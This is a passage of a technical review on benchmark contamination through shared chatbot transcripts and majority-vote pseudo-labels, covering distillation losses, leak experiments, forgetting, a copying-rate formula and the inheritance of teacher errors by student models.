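A model that learns from labels it generates can reinforce its mistakes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong label. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different one.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the bag question, 3/5, in 60% of its attempts and 12/25 in the other 40%. A vote among three attempts will be wrong about 35% of the time. With 64 attempts and ties broken at random, this falls to about 5%, so taking more samples prevents most of the errors. But if the model gives 12/25 in 60% of its attempts, taking more samples makes the vote less accurate. A vote among 64 will be wrong about 95% of the time, and training will then reward the model for calculating as if the ball were put back in the bag.

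The error can then grow, because each round of training makes the winning answer more common in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, and *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. The risk is greatest on hard questions. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the correct answer often loses the vote on complex reasoning tasks, sometimes because the model consistently makes the same mistake.

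A wrong label does less damage when the model's mistakes are scattered. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the correct label for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. The model gave many different wrong answers, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts. If the label is wrong, an attempt with some other wrong answer still gets a reward of 0, as it would with the official key. This helps explain how the model improved so much from such poor labels. On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter version ended up more than 20 points above its majority vote's initial accuracy.

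GPQA offers only four options per question, so wrong attempts are much more likely to agree with a wrong label. That may be one reason the gains there were so small, with a slight loss for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Lack of knowledge is another plausible reason, since voting cannot give a model a chemical fact it never learned.

Difficulty also matters within a single benchmark. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain to the model's limited prior knowledge.

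Information from outside the model can break the cycle. *Tool Verification* uses an external tool to check the solutions, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. A stronger teacher's answer in a shared transcript can also break the cycle for a question that the student usually gets wrong, if the teacher got it right.

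## What the attached solution adds

Training a student model on a shared transcript is ordinary distillation from a stronger model's solution, except that the prompt is a benchmark question. The effect depends on what the solution contains, how often the student trains on it and what training follows.

### Training on the teacher's reply

Call the question *q* and the teacher's reply *o*, with tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises this loss:

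L = −log p(*o* | *q*) = −∑ₜ log p(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁)

The sum is over the tokens of the reply. A term is close to zero when the student already assigns high probability to the teacher's next token, given the question and the reply so far.

The final answer might take up five of the 1,115 tokens in an average ShareChat reply, so more than 99% of the terms in the loss come from the working. If *q* is the question, *w* the working and *a* the final answer, the loss is the sum of −log p(*w* | *q*) and −log p(*a* | *q*, *w*). The second part is usually small because the student predicts the answer with the teacher's working already in its context. After "6/20 + 6/20 = 12/20", for example, a student can predict 3/5 without having memorized the bag question. A transcript therefore mainly trains the student to write the working, and the answer follows from it. Scores may improve less on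 tests that require an answer with no working.

Classical distillation uses more information. Suppose the bag question has four options, and the teacher gives 3/5 a probability of 70%, 12/25 a probability of 25%, and the other two 5% between them. The student trains to match all four numbers, so it also learns that 12/25 is the tempting mistake. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, write the loss for this kind of training as

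L = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft

L_hard is the usual loss on the correct labels, L_soft measures how far the student's scores for the options are from the teacher's, and α sets the balance between them.

A transcript records only one draw from the teacher's probabilities. In this example, the page will show 3/5 about 70% of the time and 12/25 about 25% of the time. Whichever answer it shows, the loss is lowest when the student assigns that answer a probability of 1. Averaged over many independent replies to the same question, the loss would be lowest when the student's probabilities matched the teacher's, but a single page doesn't show how likely the teacher was to give a different answer.

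### The nearest experiment

The closest test of this kind of leak is in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used six benchmarks with 1,244 questions in total, mostly mathematics, and leaked a random half of each benchmark. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote the solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every leaked question with its solution. They trained for five passes through the data, so each solution appeared 15 times. They trained a control model on only the 10,000 ordinary examples.

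The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over several attempts at each question.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary examples only | With leaked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 36.48 | 44.35 | 53.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.20 | 40.34 | 49.58 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.50 | 24.79 | 31.62 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.83 | 23.54 | 32.73 |
| Minerva Math | 28.58 | 34.24 | 40.74 |
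| AMC 2023 | 52.50 | 63.20 | 74.92 |
| Average | 27.18 | 38.41 | 47.23 |

The leaked solutions raised scores by 8.82 points on average, with gains on every benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 7.43 points, from 33.25% to 40.68%, in a version with 30,000 ordinary examples and nine copies of each leaked solution.

The contaminated model also trained on about 1,900 more examples than the control, but another comparison makes this an unlikely explanation. When Wang and colleagues leaked all six benchmarks in full, in a training set of about 13,700 examples, the model averaged 53.27%. A model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.47%. A model trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples averaged 61.18%, but it still scored lower than the contaminated model on Minerva Math, at 37.50% against 44.49%.

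The paper does not specify whether the scores in the table cover all the questions or only the leaked half. They probably cover all of them, because leaking the other half raised the average by another 6 points, which would be hard to explain if the first scores had excluded those questions. If the scores do cover all the questions and each solution helped only with its own question, the gain on the leaked half would be nearly 18 points. It would be smaller if the student also improved on the unleaked questions. The paper does not give separate scores for the two halves, which would distinguish these possibilities.

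Wang and colleagues also tried adding the test questions to reinforcement learning, without any written solutions. They used GRPO, which favours solutions that score above the average of the model's attempts at the same question. The rewards came from the answer key. After fine-tuning on ordinary examples, Qwen averaged 39.72% with the test questions in the reinforcement-learning data and 40.53% without them. Llama's average was higher with them, at 37.59% against 35.37%.

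When every attempt at a hard question fails, the student learns nothing from GRPO, because every reward equals the average. A teacher's solution gives the student something to imitate even on a question it has never solved. The small effect for Qwen is weak evidence that questions without solutions are harmless. The runs were short, with one pass through about 5,300 questions, and Zuo and colleagues obtained large gains from this kind of training even without the answer key.

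The experiment shows that training on the questions with solutions raises scores. It cannot separate the effect of the working from that of the final answer, because no model was trained on the questions with only the final answers.

Most of the gain survived later training. After reinforcement learning on clean questions, the contaminated Qwen model averaged 45.55%, 5 points above the clean model given the same training. Four more passes of fine-tuning on ordinary examples left it at 47.52%, slightly higher than before.

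In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues started from models already trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned each one for seven passes on only the leaked half of the benchmarks.

| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.38 | 60.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.42 | 57.10 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.47 | 47.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.83 | 69.24 |

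The 14-billion-parameter model rose from 44.44% to 64.58% on AIME 2025, so a model that already reasons well can still gain a lot from leaked solutions. The gains shrank when Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary examples back in. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 55.27% instead of 60.14%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended slightly below where it had started. Leaked transcripts in a real training set would nearly always be mixed with other data.

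The results are a poor guide to what one stray transcript would do, because QwQ-32B had 64 tries at each question and Wang and colleagues used the answer key to pick a correct solution if there was one. A person who pastes a question into a chatbot normally gets one reply and has no key to check it against. On average across the benchmarks, QwQ-32B solved 86% of the questions at least once, though only 57% for Minerva Math. When all 64 tries failed, the student trained on a wrong solution.

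The student also had heavy exposure to leaked solutions. They made up 16% of its fine-tuning examples, and it was trained on each one 15 times. A test question in the 100,000 WildChat conversations that Lambert and colleagues used might appear only once.

### Answer, text or method

A student can learn a worked solution's final answer, its text, or a method that works on new questions. Any of these earns the point on the original question.

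In the bag example, a student needs a method to solve the problem with a different number of balls. A student that only remembers the text can reproduce the two products and their sum, but may fail if someone just rewords the problem.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, used changes like these to find out what their models had learned. They pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, each with an official worked solution. No chatbot wrote these solutions, so the experiment concerns worked solutions in general.

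With 10 copies or fewer, accuracy stayed close to that of an uncontaminated model. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers, but not both. In each case, accuracy fell to almost zero at every dose they tried. The models had memorised text that depended on the exact question, and could not answer a reworded version even though the final answer was the same. But without the leak, models this small could solve practically none of the problems, so they had little chance of learning a method. A more capable student might learn more from the same pages.

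One copy of the test did have an effect, though accuracy did not reveal it. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on the official solutions as training compute *C* increased:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and C₀ and α are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to the one in the distillation loss). They estimated E at 3.594 for models trained without contamination. Nearly all the models trained on even one copy had a lower loss. The estimate extrapolates from small models, so the comparison with unlimited compute is shaky. Still, a single copy clearly made the solutions more predictable, though not enough to raise the score.

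The length of a solution helps explain the gap between loss and accuracy. A model that recites a solution has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 1,115-token reply about once in 74,000 attempts.

In practice, later tokens are often easier because the earlier ones narrow down what can follow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at position *t* in a solution is roughly E + A · t^(−α), with new constants fitted for each model. The chance of reciting the whole solution is the exponential of minus the sum of these losses:

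- If E is clearly above zero, every extra token adds a fixed penalty, and long solutions soon become practically impossible.
- If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the sum keeps growing but more slowly. The model can recite fairly long solutions and fails on very long ones.
- If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the sum levels off, so the model has a reasonable chance of reciting a solution of any length. Only heavily contaminated models reached this point.

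Randomness in the model's output makes recitation harder. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable token, and at a temperature of 0 it never does. Accuracy held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, a model that had seen 1,000 copies scored about one-fortieth of its score at 0, no better than an uncontaminated model. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

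This makes word-for-word recitation an unlikely explanation for the gains Wang and colleagues found. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens, and reasoning models typically write thousands of tokens. The student models more likely memorized final answers or important steps, or became better at that kind of problem.

Wang and colleagues favour the last explanation. When they fine-tuned the reasoning models on the leaked half, the models' confidence in their replies rose by a similar margin on the unleaked half. This left most contamination detectors performing close to chance. But a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and the same change could occur if the models had only picked up QwQ-32B's way of writing.

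### Small doses and forgetting

Multiple-choice tests seem to need a much smaller dose. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text that included questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks with their correct answers. They compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on 10,000 similar ones kept out of the training data.

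| Parameters | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22 | 48.14 | 56.92 | 96.45 |
| 350 million | 44.72 | 55.69 | 69.90 | 95.50 |
| 774 million | 49.16 | 64.76 | 81.30 | 96.05 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06 | 67.61 | 82.32 | 95.40 |

The 350-million-parameter model is close in size to the largest one that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, and both had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Four copies raised its multiple-choice accuracy by 11 points, while 10 copies of MATH had almost no effect on Schaeffer's model. The most likely reason is that the multiple-choice model only has to rate the right option above a few others, without writing anything, so a slight preference is enough. In preliminary runs with a single copy, which is the closest case to one stray web page, Bordt and colleagues often found a difference of only one or two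 points.

Those models were all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Many developers train for much longer, and the extra text can erase the leak's effect. When Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model on 15 times as much text, 12 copies no longer made a detectable difference.

In another run, all the leaked questions appeared in one stretch of training. After about 12.5 billion tokens of new text, even questions that had appeared 144 times had lost their whole advantage. When the later training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, part of the advantage remained.

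The effect also holds for a larger model. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of each question from four benchmarks into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued pretraining for 13% of the time left in the original schedule, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step, so the direct contribution of an early update fades. Bordt and colleagues used the published settings and an assumed rate of decay to estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end of training. The estimate is rough because they could not rerun training at that scale.

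Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh text dilutes heavy contamination. In their experiments, fine-tuning on MATH's training problems, which are not in the test, lowered the loss on the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test but raised it for models that had seen more than 10. The more contaminated models were getting better at new problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. The forgetting had the larger effect, so fine-tuning on legitimate training problems can make a contaminated model look worse.

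The same transcript is probably more damaging in a fine-tuning set than in a web crawl, although none of these experiments compared the two stages directly. Web pages usually enter during pretraining, and a great deal of other text may follow them. Fine-tuning comes close to the end of training, so much less new material follows to displace what the model learned. The lasting gains that Wang and colleagues measured fit this pattern, but their later training was brief.

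### Teachers that had already seen the test

The teacher may itself have trained on the benchmark. Mansurov and colleagues showed that a student can then benefit without seeing a test question. They trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond until it scored 95%. They then trained a new student on MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, to match the teacher's scores for each option. The student reached 73.9% on GPQA Diamond. Both models were two-layer versions of BERT, an old and very small language model that otherwise scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give.

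The medical content mattered less than one might expect, since the student still scored 56.6% on GPQA Diamond when Mansurov and colleagues replaced all the answer options with random characters. By matching the teacher's scores on thousands of inputs, it had apparently copied how the teacher responds to text in general, including what the teacher had memorised. The effect was weaker in larger and more modern models, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student reaching 39.4%.

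The teacher's scores were essential in this experiment. With α at 0, the student learned only from the official medical answers and stayed at 25.8%. With α at 0.1, it reached 48.5%. Mansurov and colleagues did not test a student that saw only the teacher's chosen option, which would have been closer to a transcript.

However, exact scores are not always necessary. *Training on the Test Model* (Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney, 2024) studied models that rank documents for a search engine. Test data made up less than 0.1% of the contaminated teachers' training examples. One method gave the student only the order in which the teacher ranked the documents. On a test of searches about COVID-19, the student scored 0.718 out of 1 for placing relevant documents near the top when its teacher was contaminated, and 0.604 when its teacher was clean. On another test, from 2020, the same method gave a slightly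 lower score with the contaminated teacher than with the clean one.

A teacher's rankings of several documents for each of many searches still reveal much more about it than one written reply does. Both studies also used classification or ranking tasks, and their students trained on large numbers of the teacher's judgements. They are not evidence that shared transcripts about unrelated subjects can pass on a teacher's memory of a benchmark.

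When a user pastes in a test question that a contaminated teacher has memorised, the reply may contain the official answer even if the teacher could not have worked it out. The working may be wrong, as it was when Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct 237 after deriving the wrong fraction. A student trained on such a reply could answer the test question correctly but learn a derivation that fails on every similar problem.

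## How much copied answers can raise a score

A short formula gives a rough idea of how far copied answers can move a score. It is an illustration, not a published or fitted model, and it needs four quantities:

- s is the student's accuracy without any leak.
- t is the teacher's accuracy on the same benchmark, according to the answer key.
- c is the coverage of the benchmark by the student's training transcripts.
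- r is the copying rate, the probability that the student gives the teacher's final answer to a covered question because it trained on that answer.

Suppose that neither coverage nor copying depends on the question. On a covered question, the student copies with probability r and is then right with probability t. Otherwise it answers on its own and is right with probability s. Its accuracy on covered questions is therefore (1 − r)s + rt, while its accuracy on the others stays at s. Weighting the two groups by c and 1 − c gives

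expected score = s + c · r · (t − s)

### A worked example

Suppose a student model scores 50% on a benchmark on its own and its teacher scores 85%. The transcripts cover 20% of the questions, and the student copies the teacher's answer on 60% of those. The student's expected score is 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.542, a gain of 4.2 points. If the official answer key had leaked instead, every copied answer would be correct and the expected score would be 56.0%.

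Copying also makes the student miss some questions it would have got right. Of the 200 covered questions, the teacher gets 170 right and misses 30, and the student copies 18 of those misses. Suppose the student alone would have got 100 of the 200 right, made up of 6 of the teacher's 30 misses (20%) and 94 of the other 170. That leaves 76 questions that the teacher gets right and the student alone would have missed. Copying gains 60% of those 76, or 45.6 questions, and loses 60% of the 6, or 3.6. The net gain is 42 questions, which is the 4.2 points from the formula.

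The 20% is a guess, but the net gain does not depend on it. If the student alone would have correctly answered half of the questions the teacher missed, copying would gain 51 correct answers and lose 9, for the same net gain of 42.

### The teacher's accuracy as a ceiling

A student that copied every answer would score 85% on the covered questions, the same as the teacher. Under the formula's assumptions, copying cannot take the student past the teacher. A student that somehow copied only where it would otherwise be wrong could reach 88%, because it would get the teacher's 170 questions right plus 6 that the teacher gets wrong.

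If the teacher is weaker than the student, t − s is negative and copying lowers the score. With the same coverage and copying rate, a student that scores 85% on its own would fall to 82% after training on answers from a teacher that scores 60%.

Old transcripts can therefore harm a newer model. The ChatGPT conversations that Yan and colleagues collected run from May 2023 to August 2025 and span four model upgrades, so the dataset mixes answers from models of very different strength. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model write new replies to a random sample of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A reward model, which scores the quality of replies, rated the new reply above the original 88% of the time. This measures general quality, not accuracy on test questions, but it suggests how quickly logged replies become outdated. Developers avoid this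 problem if they replace the old answers with ones from a newer model.

### Coverage and the copying rate

The gain is at most c(t − s), so it is small when coverage is small. The table shows the gain in percentage points when the teacher is 35 points better than the student.

| Coverage | r = 0.1 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
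| 50% | 1.75 | 10.5 | 17.5 |

The overlaps of roughly 9% to 19% between LMSYS-Chat-1M and several benchmarks fall near the two middle rows of the table. The gains in those rows are hard to detect on a short test. If a model gets half of its answers right, its score has a standard error of 1.6 points on 1,000 questions and 3.6 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

A copying rate of 0.6 is probably too high for a stray transcript. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, half of the questions were leaked, the teacher solved 86% of those, and one student's score rose from 38.4% to 47.2%. If the scores cover the whole benchmarks, the formula gives a rough copying rate of about 0.37. For individual benchmarks, the rate ranges from 0.20 on AIME 2025 to 0.64 on AMC 2023, though these tests have only 30 and 40 problems. For the Llama student, the average is 0.28.

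These rates include any general improvement as well as copying, and the Qwen student trained on each solution 15 times. A student that trains on a solution only once will probably copy it much less often. At a rate of 0.05, the gain in the worked example falls from 4.2 points to 0.35.

The rate r also varies between models, so no single value will suit every student. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from the same number of copies of a test, but also lost that advantage more easily when they trained for longer on fresh text.

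### Which conversations people share

The formula assumes that shared answers are as accurate as the teacher's answers in general. But people choose which conversations to share, and they may favour successes or failures. If a wrong answer is k times as likely to be shared as a right one, the accuracy of the shared answers is

t / (t + k(1 − t))

If the teacher is right 85% of the time and its wrong answers are twice as likely to be shared as its correct ones (k = 2), 74% of the shared answers are correct, and the gain in the worked example falls from 4.2 points to 2.9. If wrong answers are only half as likely to be shared, 92% of the shared answers are correct and the gain rises to 5.0 points. Wrong answers would have to be about 5.7 times as likely to be shared before copying stopped helping this student.

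Surprising answers have a larger effect, because the questions they come from may be ones where the student is unusually weak or strong. For example, someone might post a solution because earlier models could not solve the problem. If the teacher is right on 95% of such questions and the student alone on 20%, the student's score rises by 9 points at the same coverage and copying rate. People might also post the teacher's blunders on easy questions. If the teacher is right on 20% of those and the student alone on 90%, the score falls by 8.4 points.

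The evidence on what people share is mixed. Yan and colleagues think users probably choose conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. A moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in their dataset as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, and replies were about twice as long as WildChat's. A language model judged that, in the shared conversations, ChatGPT fully dealt with 83% of what users wanted and Perplexity with 67%. But a complete answer can still be wrong, and the researchers had no unshared conversations from the same services for comparison.

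Programmers often share conversations that don't solve their problem. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, searched GitHub's issue pages, where programmers discuss bugs and requests, for every ChatGPT link posted between January 2023 and April 2024. They rated 62% of the 686 conversations about resolving an issue as helpful. They looked for praise, approving emojis or signs that someone had used the suggestion, and generally counted a conversation as unhelpful if they found none, so the true share may be higher. Incorrect information was one of the most common faults in the unhelpful replies. Many of these programmers presumably posted the link before they knew whether the suggestion worked, so they could not have chosen to share only suggestions that did.

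On social media, people seem more likely to share striking chatbot output. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of online creative communities, found that posts often included prompts, partial transcripts or screenshots of interesting outputs and unexpected failures. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) analysed screenshots of chatbot conversations from Reddit and describes them as "self-selected, often sensational snippets" that overrepresent extreme exchanges. Neither study is about exam questions, and a crawler that collects only text would miss the screenshots.

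Nobody appears to have graded a sample of shared answers to benchmark questions and compared them with the same model's ordinary answers, so it is uncertain whether the shared ones are more or less accurate. The difference probably varies between sites, with more failures on a forum for amusing screenshots than on one for homework help.

### When the same question appears many times

Some questions recur because they are famous, and models copy repeated answers more often. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model still did measurably better on questions it had seen 144 times with their correct answers after training on five times the compute-optimal amount of further text.

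But a hundred transcripts of the same question add no more coverage than one. Suppose that 20 of the 200 covered questions in the worked example are famous and have a copying rate of 0.95, while the other 180 have a rate of 0.10. The average rate is then 0.185, and the gain is only 1.3 points. A copying rate measured on famous questions would greatly overstate the effect on the whole benchmark. The student may also already know the famous answers from other pages, which would reduce the gain further.

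Repeated questions also come with different answers. If the student gives the most common answer, errors in the transcripts may partly cancel out. Suppose three transcripts answer the same question, each has an 85% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. At least two will be right 94% of the time, which would raise the ceiling from 85% to 94% and the gain in the worked example to 5.3 points.

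Models can outperform the sources they learned from without any explicit vote. *Transcendence* (2024) describes chess models that outplayed the people whose games they had learned from. Sampling at a low temperature has the effect of a majority vote among those players. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the fine-tuned model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. In the same type of experiment, accuracy at a temperature of 1 stayed close to a single expert's.

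Real chatbots' errors are much less random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Several transcripts of a question may therefore slightly raise the highest score that copying can produce, but weaker teachers' shared wrong answers can also outnumber a strong teacher's correct one.

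A student can also outperform each of its teachers if people take questions to the model that answers them best. Abreu and colleagues showed that this works when experts write mostly about what they know. Chatbot users show signs of sorting their questions this way, since Yan and colleagues found that technical requests were most common on Claude. But users may choose a service for its reputation or price, and the best-known model for a subject is not always the most accurate.

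### When users object to an answer

Users often react to a reply in their next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 485 of the first 1,000 in WildChat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) classified users' reactions to answers they could check. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 30.3% of cases in shared conversations from ShareChat, compared with 25.2% in WildChat. So people also share conversations that did not go smoothly.

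An objection doesn't guarantee a better answer. Biswas and Lin found that users who had just disputed an answer disputed the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% for users who had just accepted one. They did not check whether the users were right, and some of the difference arises because certain conversations are more argumentative throughout. Liu and colleagues compared chatbots' first replies with their replies after negative feedback. A reward model rated the second reply higher 58% of the time when it was given the feedback, but only 25% of the time without it. The revised replies often addressed the complaint but were worse answers to the original request.

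Corrections probably have little effect on the score. A benchmark gives the student only a question, which is all the teacher had when it wrote its first reply. The student learned to write the corrected reply only when it follows a first answer and a user's complaint. Corrections would matter more if a developer kept just the question and the last reply. If users had successfully corrected a third of the teacher's mistakes, t would then rise from 85% to 90%, adding 0.6 points to the gain in the worked example. If the teacher had instead given up correct answers under pressure from users, the gain would shrink.

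### Gains on questions outside the transcripts

A student that learns a method from the worked solutions may improve on questions that it never saw. If its accuracy on uncovered questions changes by m, the formula becomes

expected score = s + c · r · (t − s) + (1 − c) · m

The results from Wang and colleagues give a very rough estimate of m. Leaking the first half of the questions added 8.8 points, and leaking the second half added only about 6 more, perhaps because the first half had already helped with the unleaked questions. On that assumption, accuracy rose by about 15 points on leaked questions and 3 points on unleaked ones. These numbers come from comparing separate training runs, so chance could account for much of the difference.

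In the worked example, an improvement of 3 points on the 800 uncovered questions would add 24 correct answers and raise the total gain from 4.2 points to 6.6. More than a third of the gain would then come from questions that no transcript contained, and a search for leaked questions would not reveal the source of that part. The value of m can also be negative. A student that learned from a transcript to put the ball back in the bag could lose points on every similar probability problem in the benchmark.

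## Whether the student repeats the teacher's wrong answers

A student that copies answers from transcripts should copy the wrong ones too. On leaked questions that the teacher missed, it should therefore give the teacher's exact wrong answer more often than an otherwise identical model trained without the transcripts. Right answers are much weaker evidence of copying, because a student that answers 3/5 to the bag question may have worked it out. An answer of 12/25 is more suspicious, although the student could have made the same mistake independently.

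Let b be the probability that the untrained copy gives the teacher's wrong answer to such a question. If r is the copying rate, the trained student gives that answer with probability

r + (1 − r)b

Copying raises the probability by r(1 − b), so copying is easiest to detect when b is small. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for leaked benchmark questions. But researchers have planted errors in teacher models, traced individual mistakes from teacher to student, and measured how often separately trained models make the same mistake.

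### Errors planted in a teacher

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models eight items to score, such as products for a shopping query, and asked for a list with one entry per item. They fine-tuned each teacher on lists of which about 20% stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then left out the last item in 19% to 22% of replies. Before distillation, the students left it out at most once in 808 replies, so b was close to zero.

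The researchers trained students in three ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning on fixed replies from the teacher, which is the closest to training on transcripts. The other two were forms of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own reply and the teacher supplies a training signal for each token. If p(v) is the student's probability for the next token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the losses in these two methods are

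forward KL = ∑ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

reverse KL = ∑ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the error rate on new prompts.

| Student | Teacher's error rate (%) | Fixed teacher replies | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4 | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
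| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0 | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Students trained on fixed replies ended up making the error about as often as their teachers. They had a different starting point and more training steps than the students trained with reverse KL, but fine-tuning still passed on the error in every run when the researchers matched both conditions.

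Reverse KL passed on almost nothing because it gives little weight to tokens that the student rarely writes. Suppose the teacher stops early with probability q = 0.2 and the student with probability p = 0.0007. With learning rate η, and logit x = log(x / (1 − x)), the student's log-odds of stopping early initially change at these approximate rates each time it reaches that point:

forward KL: 2η(q − p) ≈ 0.4η

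reverse KL: 2ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p) ≈ 0.008η

The push towards the error is about 50 times weaker under reverse KL than under forward KL. To test this explanation, Li, Jiang and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL update at that one decision to the size of the forward-KL update. The student then picked up the error in every run, with both pairs of models. The formulas correctly predict which loss passes on a rare error, but not how fast the student picks it up.

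Fixed transcripts lack this protection. They already contain the teacher's wrong tokens, and fine-tuning raises the probability of those tokens even if the student was initially unlikely to produce them.

Even reverse KL may only delay an error. When the researchers trained for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired it. Qwen3 students that already made the error in just 0.11% of their replies were making it at least half as often as the teacher within 42 steps. Students probably already give many of the teacher's wrong answers to test questions more often than that, because teacher and student often tend to make the same mistakes.

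The teacher's training signal can also favour a wrong solution over a right one. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the reverse-KL losses of right and wrong solutions that Qwen3-1.7B had written to the same question. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the wrong solution had the lower loss on 50.4% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The habit of giving incomplete lists carries over to new prompts, unlike a copied benchmark answer, which applies to only one question. A planted error that set the wrong limit on the number of results in database queries was a little closer to a wrong answer. After 84 steps, this error appeared in 12.8% of the replies of students trained with forward KL and in none with reverse KL.

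Students can also adopt only part of an error. When a teacher replaced an item's ID with a specific ten-token wrong ID, a student trained with forward KL learned to depart from the real ID but not to write the teacher's version. A student might similarly go wrong where its teacher did but reach a different answer, which a count of exact matches would miss.

Testers can miss an inherited error if they look only at the student's most probable reply. The Qwen3 students almost always produced complete lists at temperature 0, even though they made the error at the teacher's rate when sampled at temperature 1.

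### Mistakes traced from teacher to student

The clearest evidence that students inherit individual mistakes comes from particle physics. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), Agarwal, Khare and Kumar distilled six teachers into five small students, giving 30 teacher-student pairs. The models classify jets, sprays of particles from collisions, by whether a top quark produced them. Each distilled student learned from both the true labels and the teacher's predicted probabilities. As a control, the researchers trained the same student on the labels alone.

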